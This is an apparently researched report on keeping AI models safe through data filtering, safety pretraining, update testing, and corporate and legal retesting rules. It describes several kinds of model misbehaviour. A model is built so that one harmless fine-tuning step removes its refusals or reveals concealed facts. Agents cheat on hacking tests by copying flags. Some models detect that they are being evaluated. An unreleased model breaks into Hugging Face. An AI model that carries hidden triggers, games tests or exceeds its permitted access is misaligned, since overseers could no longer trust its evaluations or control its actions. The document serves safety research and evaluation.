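The model trained on 4chan data started out more toxic than the clean model but was less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues found that it had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made the behaviour easier to suppress without affecting anything else. The benefit of steering shrank when the share of toxic text rose above 10%. Under automated attacks, the 4chan model with strong steering gave harmful answers to 38.5% of requests, compared with 46% for the clean model.

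O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge but not tendencies. Precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents, and a model not trained on them cannot easily work them out. Insults, however, use common words. Compliance with harmful requests does not depend on rare documents either, because a model that has learned to follow ordinary instructions can also follow harmful ones. Removing examples of bad behaviour may therefore mainly keep the model from learning to recognise it.

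Rathi and Radford's results fit this account. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with the stricter token filter refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests noticeably more often. The researchers think its task was easy because it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so even a knowledge filter can make refusals less precise.

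The division between knowledge and tendencies has at least one exception. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from a model's training data, including stories about villainous machines. They gave the filtered and unfiltered models scenarios with a good and a bad choice, such as whether to make a successor secretly loyal to itself. The filtered model chose the bad option 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one. Filtering can evidently change some tendencies, although these scenarios did not test whether the model would help someone write malware.

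### Adding text instead of removing it

Tice and colleagues got a larger effect by adding documents about AI systems behaving well. These made up about 1% of the training data and reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%. The team had based the documents on the same scenarios as the questions, which could have inflated the result, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents. Most of the benefit remained when the team added the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, so a developer might be able to update an existing model by training it on them.

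In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains that history to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, including ones for malware, fraud and disinformation. They also tagged harmful passages so that the model could later avoid sentences likely to lead to harmful text.

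Together, these changes cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4% in a model with 1.7 billion weights. The model mainly became less willing to produce harmful content. The rewriting deliberately kept useful information from the original pages, so there is little reason to expect a large drop in ability. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the same project, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

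The timing of the added text matters too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that received the rewritten pages and refusals from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or not at all. The models that never received them trained only on safe text, which is what a perfect toxicity filter would leave. Before any later training, these models were the least safe of the four groups in ordinary text generation, and those that started after 20% or 60% were the safest. Starting at the beginning worked best only when the model used the tags to steer its answers.

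### Would a filter work for malware?

The knowledge filters described above targeted biology, medicine and weapons, and there are reasons to expect weaker results with malware. The names of dangerous microbes and laboratory techniques are rare in ordinary writing, so a keyword list can find most of the relevant documents. Malware is harder to identify because it is made of ordinary code. Ransomware, for example, encrypts files just as a backup program does. A classifier would have to judge the programmer's intent, which the code may not show.

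A filter also tends to damage a model's knowledge of the subjects closest to the filter's target. In Anthropic's experiments, an overly strict weapons filter mainly hurt knowledge of chemistry and biology. For malware, the closest subjects are programming and computer defence, which many customers want a model to do well. A model that had never read security advisories would be poor at helping defenders.

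The largest gains in hacking ability came from practice, so even a perfect filter for web text would miss much of the problem. A developer could withhold hacking exercises, detailed logs of attacks, and worked solutions like those in CyberFactory. These collections are much smaller than a web crawl and easier to identify, but removing them would also make models meant for defenders less capable.

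A narrow filter could still be worthwhile. Working attack code for a particular flaw is precise and fairly rare, which makes it more like the biology material that O'Brien and colleagues removed. The filter would be most useful for a model without internet access.

### Phishing and disinformation

Phishing is an even less promising target for filtering, because it requires no rare knowledge. If a developer removed every known phishing email from the training data, the model could still learn the style from genuine messages. Filtering might help more in later training, where a developer could leave out conversations selected or scored for how persuasive they were, but that material could also be useful for advertising or public health campaigns.

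A model can contribute to disinformation by writing persuasively or by repeating a particular false story from its training data. Persuasive writing is as hard to filter out as phishing, but a specific false claim, such as that a small town has a secret military base, may appear on only a few websites. Removing known propaganda sites such as the Pravda network from a crawl could therefore make a model less likely to repeat their stories to someone who asks in good faith.

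### Finding harmless examples that weaken refusals

Filtering out harmful content does little about harmless examples that make a model more compliant. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a filter for these examples in *DataShield*. They recorded the model's internal activity for two answers to each of 100 harmful requests, one that complied and one that refused. The average difference in activity between the two kinds of answer gave them a direction that represents compliance. They scored each example in a harmless training set by how far its answer would push the model in that direction.

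The team fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples from each of two public instruction collections, Alpaca and Dolly. They then repeated the training without the highest-scoring 20% of examples. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm, the general set of harmful requests that the telecom experiments also used.

| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on everything | After fine-tuning without the worst 20% |
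|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

The filter helped in every case, but the rate always stayed above its starting point, usually far above it. Adding refusals to the training data, which a developer could combine with filtering, worked better in the experiments described earlier, although those used different models and tasks.

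An ordinary harm filter was worse than DataShield at finding the risky examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, rated most dangerous. The attack success rate rose to 43.8%, not much more than the 36.8% for examples chosen at random. The 1,000 examples that DataShield ranked highest raised it to 63.8%.

Open-ended questions with long answers tended to be the riskiest, but Bach and colleagues found that short-answer tasks did the most damage. They chose examples by how strongly each one changed the model's weights, which may identify a different kind of risk. Until someone explains the disagreement, developers cannot safely filter by length alone.

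Each of these filters will let some harmful training data through. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

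## Testing a model before and after an update

Because every filter misses something, a developer also has to measure what the updated model can do. A higher score on a hacking test could come from new skill, or from fewer refusals, a better search tool, leaked answers or chance, and a good comparison separates these explanations.

### Six versions of one model

The tester makes two copies of the old model and trains one on the new data. The other, the control, is trained on the same amount of neutral text, such as pages about cooking and sport from the same crawl. Both copies then get the same instruction and refusal training as the old model. The tester also makes a helpful-only version of the old model and of each copy, which gives six models to compare. As in the Twitter/X experiment, the control separates the effect of the content from the effect of extra training.

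Fine-tuning on neutral text alone can raise a model's score. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking to suppress models' biology knowledge, but the models quickly recovered it when fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia articles. If a web refresh had included those articles along with biology pages, a tester without a control might have attributed the recovery to the biology pages.

The helpful-only versions must also be treated identically, as gpt-oss and o4-mini were in OpenAI's comparison. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do if misused.

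The tests before and after the update must also use the same tools and time limits. Wei and colleagues raised an unchanged model's scores on three sets of hacking tasks by allowing it up to 10 attempts instead of one, or 30 rounds of commands instead of 10. Each increase helped less than the one before. They recommend raising both limits until the scores level off, because a test that stops early can underestimate the model's ability.

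Suppose the helpful-only versions solve 30% of the tasks before the update, 33% after neutral training and 38% after training on the new data. Then:

gain from extra training = 33 − 30 = 3 points

gain from the new content = 38 − 33 = 5 points

The table shows how to read other patterns, provided that the differences are too large to be chance.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The updated helpful-only version beats both the old one and the control | The new data raised ability |
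| The updated and control helpful-only versions improve equally | Extra training raised ability or brought back a suppressed skill |
| The released version gives more harmful answers, but the helpful-only scores stay the same | Willingness rose |
| The helpful-only version improves, but the released version still refuses | Ability rose behind intact refusals |
| The released version gives more harmful answers, but the helpful-only version gets worse | Willingness rose and ability fell |
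| The gain disappears when both versions can search the web | The update taught the model things that a user could look up |
| The gain appears only on old, public tasks | The answers leaked into the training data |

Ability behind intact refusals still matters, because a later update or an open-weight model's users may remove them.

### Choosing what to measure

For malware and hacking, the best tasks require the model to do something that a program can check, as in CyberGym. Someone should still read the logs, because a model can sometimes pass the check without hacking anything. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag tasks. Depending on the task set, only 62% to 87% of the flags came from a demonstrated break-in. Sometimes the flag was stored where the model could simply read it.

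Counting only demonstrated break-ins lowered the models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed their ranking. This standard may be too strict, because in 115 of the 127 cases where the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning, human reviewers concluded that the model had worked it out. They found nine cases of recall from training. A quick search of the logs for suspicious commands did not separate demonstrated break-ins from unsupported results, flagging 28.2% of the former and 29.0% of the latter, so a reviewer has to follow each attempt from start to finish.

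Testing phishing and persuasion requires trials with people. The tester randomly assigns participants to text from the old, control or updated helpful-only version, and neither the participants nor the people who analyse the results know which version wrote each text. For phishing, the tester counts clicks on a harmless link. Volunteers may be unusually careful, but this affects the results for every version, so the comparison remains useful. For political persuasion, the tester can measure changes of opinion as Hackenburg and colleagues did, using several prompts.

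To measure willingness, the tester sends each released version the same harmful requests several times and judges the whole answer, not just its opening words. The tester also sends harmless requests that sound dangerous, to check whether the developer has protected the model by making it refuse too much. A model may also behave well because it detects the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated.

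### Why knowledge quizzes mislead

Multiple-choice tests are cheap and quick to mark, but a model can improve at them without learning the subject. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. An update that taught a model only to prefer long answers could therefore raise its score by 21 points.

They reduced the problem by scoring each answer separately, but this worked for only 1,076 questions because some make sense only when all the options are shown. They also made a version that excluded the questions three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868.

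In a failed experiment, the same team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to make them wrong, then trained models on the false versions, hoping to make dangerous knowledge harder to learn. Instead, quiz scores often rose for models that had trained on filtered data. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. Higher quiz scores may therefore not mean that a model has learned real biology.

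A real gain in knowledge may not help an attacker either. Milner and colleagues cite results from CAIBench, a collection of more than 10,000 security tests, in which a model's security knowledge did not translate into skill at attack or defence. A knowledge quiz is still useful as an early warning, because the developer can use a sharp rise in scores to decide which practical tasks to run next.

### Leaked answers

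People who solve a hacking task often publish an explanation, called a write-up. If a new web crawl collects the write-up, the updated model may recall the answer without having become better at hacking. Researchers call this contamination. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that it is a particular risk for models whose developers frequently refresh their training data.

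*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on how much training on a test can raise a model's score on it. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a small Qwen model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus six complete tests, each repeated three times. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for the first. In a before-and-after comparison, that 10.8-point difference would look like a substantial gain in ability.

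Recent models show signs of the same problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes asking four base models to answer test questions and then letting them continue writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with the answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one of them. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE may be able to solve some of the leaked questions without having seen them, so its true score probably lies between the two.

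The same researchers also compared Kimi K3 with its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. While solving tasks, the newer model stated rules from the hidden marking scheme on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the newer model to list its instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges that the marking program checked, although they were not in the task.

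Removing exact copies of the test from the training data is not enough, because reworded versions of the questions can remain. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for examples that posed the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in a test of basic programming. The best standard method for removing test questions caught only 6.5% of the reworded pairs in a set of competition problems, and a smaller share in the basic programming test.

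They then fine-tuned models on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning test called MuSR. At a realistic rate of about 4 reworded examples per 10,000, accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. In experiments with more concentrated data, the improvement mostly did not carry over to related tests. One related test could hardly have revealed a gain, because it was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance before and after fine-tuning. Still, when a model's score rises on the secret half of a test, testers should also try a different test of the same skill.

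Write-ups can also teach a real skill. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes how task designs that defeat AI models stop working as write-ups enter the training data. Only new tasks can show whether a model has memorised a flag or learned the technique. Memorising a flag gives it nothing of use to a criminal, but if it can apply the technique to unfamiliar software, its ability has risen as the second premise describes.

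### Keeping the answers out of the test

The most direct remedy for leaked answers is to write the tasks after the crawl ends. Live hacking competitions regularly supply new tasks. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five competitions under a single team account, forwarding only the first correct answer to each task so that the agents hardly affected the contest. The agents solved 6.3% of these tasks, compared with 14.4% of a public set from 2017 to 2023. Leaked answers may explain part of the gap, but the live tasks may also have been harder.

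Testing the old model on both the public and the new tasks helps to separate the effect of task difficulty from that of leaked answers. Suppose the old model solves 30% of the public tasks and 20% of the new ones, while the updated model solves 45% and 22%. The new tasks are harder for both models, but the update raised the score by 15 points on the public tasks and only 2 on the new ones. Most of the 15-point gain probably came from leaked answers.

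Experts can also write questions about things that have never been online. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, scientists wrote down 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not on the web. Another option is to alter familiar tasks. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, and in the *Benchleaking* experiments Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals but 68.0% of the altered versions. A model should be tested on the same altered tasks before and after an update, since altering a task can make it harder as well as less familiar.

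Search tools can leak answers during the test itself. In *CTFusion*, adding web search to an agent raised its success rate on the public tasks from 12.6% to 24.1%, but the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of them by copying a flag. In one case the agent installed a software package that contained the answers to the whole test and printed the one it needed.

Wallace and colleagues prevented this by having another model, o3, search for every website that held a task's solution or source code, then blocking those sites. They also blocked any page that contained the flag and most pages that named the task. They saw no cheating afterwards. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes subtler leaks, such as search results that reveal which test a question comes from. Blocking only the pages that contain an answer would miss these.

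### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the old model solves 30 of 100 tasks and the updated one solves 38. If the two results come from independent samples of tasks, the uncertainty in the difference is:

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 100) ≈ 0.067

95% interval = 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.067 ≈ −0.05 to +0.21

The result is consistent with anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 21. With 1,000 tasks and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to a gain of between 4 and 12 points, which would rule out the possibility of no change. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, an instruction not to use prior knowledge lowered the score from 49 to 35 solved out of 360. By the same method, that result is consistent with anything from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 9.

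A developer could misuse the wide interval by reporting "no significant increase" after a test on 100 tasks, even though such a test could easily miss a gain of 15 points. For safety decisions, the upper end of the interval matters at least as much as whether the interval includes zero.

Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise at no extra cost. Some tasks are easy for both and others are hard for both, and comparing results task by task removes this shared variation:

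variance of the difference = variance of old score + variance of new score − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend this pairing. The table shows one way the scores of 30 and 38 could arise.

| | Updated model succeeds | Updated model fails |
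|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeds | 27 | 3 |
| Old model fails | 11 | 59 |

The models differ on only 14 tasks, and the interval narrows to +1 to +15 points. If the updated model had gained 20 tasks and lost 12, the net change would still be 8, but the interval would be −3 to +19. Pairing therefore helps less when an update changes many answers, as web updates did for the small models tested on the news quizzes.

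Even the narrower interval slightly understates the uncertainty, because it relies on an approximation that works best with large samples. In an exact calculation, the chance of 14 coin tosses splitting at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 is 5.7%, just above the conventional 5% limit. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

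Six versions of a model also create 15 possible pairs. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm and all were independent, at least one false alarm would occur about 54% of the time. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends using paired tests, correcting for the number of comparisons, and allowing for groups of related questions. Ten flaws in the same program, for example, provide less evidence than ten flaws in different programs. The tester can reduce the risk of false alarms by naming the main comparison in advance, which here would be the updated helpful-only version against the control.

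Two copies of a model trained on the same data in different orders may score differently. Adding test tasks cannot correct for an unusual training run, so a developer with the budget should train several updated copies and several controls.

### Safe before an update, unsafe after it

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's answers, however thorough, can guarantee that the model will stay safe after a small, harmless update. Two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still react differently to the same training.

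A made-up network with only two weights shows why. It multiplies its input by both weights in turn. With weights of 1 and 1, or of 10 and 0.1, the output always equals the input, so no test can tell the two versions apart. During training, however, the adjustment to each weight is proportional to the size of the other. Suppose one training step subtracts 0.01 times the other weight:

first version: (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.98

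second version: (10 − 0.001) × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0

The first network has barely changed, while the second now returns zero for every input. Bakman and colleagues apply the same idea to a layer of a large network. They prove that someone could choose the weights so that one step of training on any given data, however harmless, makes the model produce a chosen forbidden answer. Someone could hide more forbidden answers this way in a model with more spare weights.

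They then built such models from Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests, but to answer them after one simulated fine-tuning step on 32 harmless examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. The table shows the share of safe responses to AdvBench requests. "Fragile" models are those trained this way.

| Data in the single training step | Ordinary Llama | Fragile Llama | Ordinary Mistral | Fragile Mistral |
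|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| Dolly examples | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| Mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one. The trigger worked on general instructions that the team had not used to build it, but mostly failed on mathematics. It also failed when the team built and tested models with a training step one-tenth the size.

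The same thing happened with hidden knowledge. The researchers trained models to conceal facts about invented authors. The fragile versions answered none of the questions about those authors before the update and all of them after one step on the Alpaca examples. The update had only uncovered the facts, but a tester might conclude that it had taught them to the model. A control update on harmless text could expose this mistake, because it would uncover the facts too.

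The researchers built these models deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training produces such extreme fragility. Their Llama and Mistral models also did not have the same outputs as the originals, so a thorough enough test might have found a difference. The practical risk is greatest for a company that fine-tunes a model from a source it does not trust. For everyone else, the problem is more often that refusals weaken gradually. In either case, passing a test before an update is not evidence that the model will pass afterward. A developer can also apply a few harmless updates to a trial copy before release and test it again.

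### Proving that an update is safe

A mathematical guarantee could in principle replace some of this testing. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region of weights within which a model is guaranteed to keep meeting a chosen standard, such as 90% accuracy on an earlier task. In the simplest version, each weight has a lower and an upper limit. If a weight may vary between 0.45 and 0.58 and an update moves it to 0.63, the method moves it back to 0.58. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

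An algorithm finds the limits by widening the ranges as far as it can while calculating the worst possible result for any combination of weights inside them. Wider ranges leave the model more room to learn.

The guarantee concerns average performance on the kind of data that the developer sampled. With *N* independent examples and an accepted chance β that the sample is misleading, the developer has to leave a margin of:

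margin = √(ln(1/β) / 2*N*)

With 1,000 examples and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error rate below 10% therefore requires a worst-case error rate on the sample of no more than about 6.1%. The guarantee does not cover attackers who send requests unlike those in the sample, and a model with a high average score may still have a few dangerous failures.

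The calculation also becomes too conservative in large networks, because the possible errors accumulate from layer to layer. The limits can become so tight that the early layers hardly change. In the tests with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept the models fixed and updated only a single layer that sorted their output into categories such as hateful and not hateful. For those classifiers, the method guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the original task, sometimes with slightly worse performance on the new one. It has not provided a comparable guarantee for a full chatbot's refusals, and such a guarantee would not limit what a helpful-only version could do.

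## When an updated model must be tested again

Testing can prevent an increase in a model's capacity for harmful content only if an update triggers a test and a bad result can stop the release. For example, OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o but still released it.

Two hypothetical updates show how the possible rules differ. In the web refresh, a developer trains its model on new web pages every month, each time using 1% of the original training's computing power. In the security fine-tune, the developer trains the same model once on hacking exercises, using 0.01% of that computing power. This raises the model's success rate on hacking tasks from 30% to 58%, about as much as in CyberFactory.

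### Possible triggers

A developer could retest after a set increase in computing power. If the total had to reach four times the original amount, the web refresh would not trigger a test for 25 years. The security fine-tune would supply only 1/30,000 of the extra computing power needed.

A developer could also retest at fixed intervals. With a six-month interval, a full test would follow every sixth web refresh, but a fine-tuned model could be in use for up to six months before it is tested. Regular tests can also reveal gains from better software around a model, even if its weights have not changed.

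A third option is to run a quick test after each update and a full one if the quick test shows a gain. A quick test with only 50 hacking tasks would put the security fine-tune's gain at between about 9 and 47 points, which is enough to trigger a full test. Slow gains are harder to detect. If each monthly web refresh added one point, comparing each version with the previous one would not show the change, but the model would gain 12 points in a year. The developer should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full test.

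A trigger based on data would require a test whenever the developer adds a new kind of material, such as hacking exercises. The developer would then know before training began that the security fine-tune needed a test. The web refresh might never require one, since each crawl looks much like the last.

Finally, a developer could fully test every release. The web refresh would need 12 full tests a year, and Cursor's Composer, which can change every five hours, would need nearly five a day.

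### What the companies have promised

The first company rules based the timing of retests mainly on computing power and time. In 2023 Anthropic committed to retesting its models after three months or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing power. That December, OpenAI planned to retest whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

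Anthropic found the three-month interval hard to keep. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

Anthropic dropped that rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The risks are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

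Hacking is not on that list, although Anthropic covers it in a separate framework for complying with California law. The fixed schedule now applies to reports, so an updated model may be in public use for months before a Risk Report covers it.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. After a later round of post-training (the training that follows pretraining), it checks for changes in the model's abilities. It repeats the full assessment if the model has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes that these could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

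DeepMind compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so the comparison includes small gains accumulated over several updates. But it uses general benchmarks, which may not measure hacking. DeepMind may also run short versions of its tests for dangerous abilities, but does not promise to do so every time.

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The framework also applies to small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because the existing version no longer suited its newest systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

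OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with European and Californian law. For models under the EU rules, OpenAI updates its risk report if a change, such as further post-training, materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if a model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. The framework allows quick tests of updated models but does not require them.

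More recently, OpenAI has added checks that do not depend on a measured gain. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. An update on new web data that used only next-token prediction would fall outside that proposal.

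### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and providers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a provider that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier risk assessment must complete a new assessment before releasing the change.

A different test applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold of one third of the original training compute. A company that uses more than that takes on a provider's duties. For a model originally trained with 10²⁶ calculations, the figures are:

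threshold = 10²⁶ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵

one web refresh = 10²⁴

security fine-tune = 10²²

Even if the monthly refreshes counted as a single modification, they would not pass the threshold until the 34th month. The security fine-tune would have to be more than 3,300 times larger to pass it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Small updates can therefore bring a model under the law. A model that started at 9.5 × 10²⁵ would cross the line after six refreshes of 1% each:

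9.5 × 10²⁵ × 1.06 ≈ 1.007 × 10²⁶

According to the National Law Review, the developer of such a model must publish a report by the time it releases a new or "substantially modified" version. The report covers basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires these large developers to explain how they decide which changes qualify.

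SB 53 does not require a model to pass a test before release. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it leaves out stricter requirements from an earlier bill, SB 1047, including safety procedures before training and annual outside audits.

These rules may change. The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) discusses a leaked draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

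### How the two updates fare

The table applies each rule to the web refresh and the security fine-tune. It assumes that the refresh produces no large gain.

| Rule | Web refresh | Security fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule from October 2024 | Full test after six months | Full test within six months |
| Anthropic's current policy | Next Risk Report | Next Risk Report, or sooner if Anthropic considers the model significantly more capable |
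| Google DeepMind's framework | Check for changes in ability | Full assessment if the check reveals the gain |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Safety review before release | Safety review, and a new risk assessment if OpenAI detects the gain |
| EU code, for the original developer | No new full assessment | New full assessment before release |
| EU guidelines, for an outside company | No provider's duties | No provider's duties |
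| SB 53 | Report only if the developer considers the change substantial | Probably a report, but the developer decides |

The rules mostly do not require a full test of the web refresh. That is reasonable if the refresh resembles the experiment in which eleven years of web crawls barely changed small models' general ability. Most of the rules cover the security fine-tune only if the developer measures hacking ability or otherwise recognises the gain. The EU's threshold for outside companies does not account for the gain because it is based only on the size of the training run.

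The rules also cover a model's willingness to produce harmful content less well than its ability to do so. If training on new web data weakened a model's refusals, the model could give many more harmful answers, but DeepMind's trigger for a new full assessment is a gain in ability. OpenAI could run its optional quick tests in response to a change in a model's risk profile, which is a broader condition. Both companies also use monitoring and other safeguards, which might still block some of the additional harmful answers.

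### Whether a bad result can stop a release

All three companies make the final decision themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. The current policy commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

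DeepMind requires internal approval before releasing a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. When judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. This is a form of the marginal gain argument, so DeepMind could block a model one year and release one with the same test result the next. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

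OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice of its internal safety group, under the oversight of a board committee. The company delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It has signed agreements giving four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Public reports from these organisations could make it harder for OpenAI to ignore a bad result.

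### How sensitive the trigger should be

The case for requiring full tests less often is that they are expensive, updates are frequent, and most updates probably add little harmful ability. Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval suggests that testing more often can make the tests worse. Safety measures already use a lot of computing power at OpenAI, where new monitoring of the most capable models adds about 20%. More frequent tests also produce more false alarms.

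Critics of lenient retesting rules can point out that a little training can change a model greatly, as in Wei and colleagues' hacking experiment and the fine-tuning on 80 telecom questions. Measures of computing power miss such cases. Anthropic acknowledged a related problem in June 2026. It proposed a compute threshold for federal law but said that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

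Triggers based on ability have a weakness too, because a developer may misjudge what its model can do. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated it. A developer could make the same mistake if it relies on a model's expected ability to decide whether an update needs testing.

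Combining the triggers would avoid much of the cost without relying on that kind of guess. The developer could run a short test of hacking and refusals on every release, compare the results with those of the last fully tested version, and run a full test after any clear gain or after six months. The web refresh would need 12 short tests and two full ones a year, while the security fine-tune would get a full test before release. No company's release rules would cover someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on a private computer.
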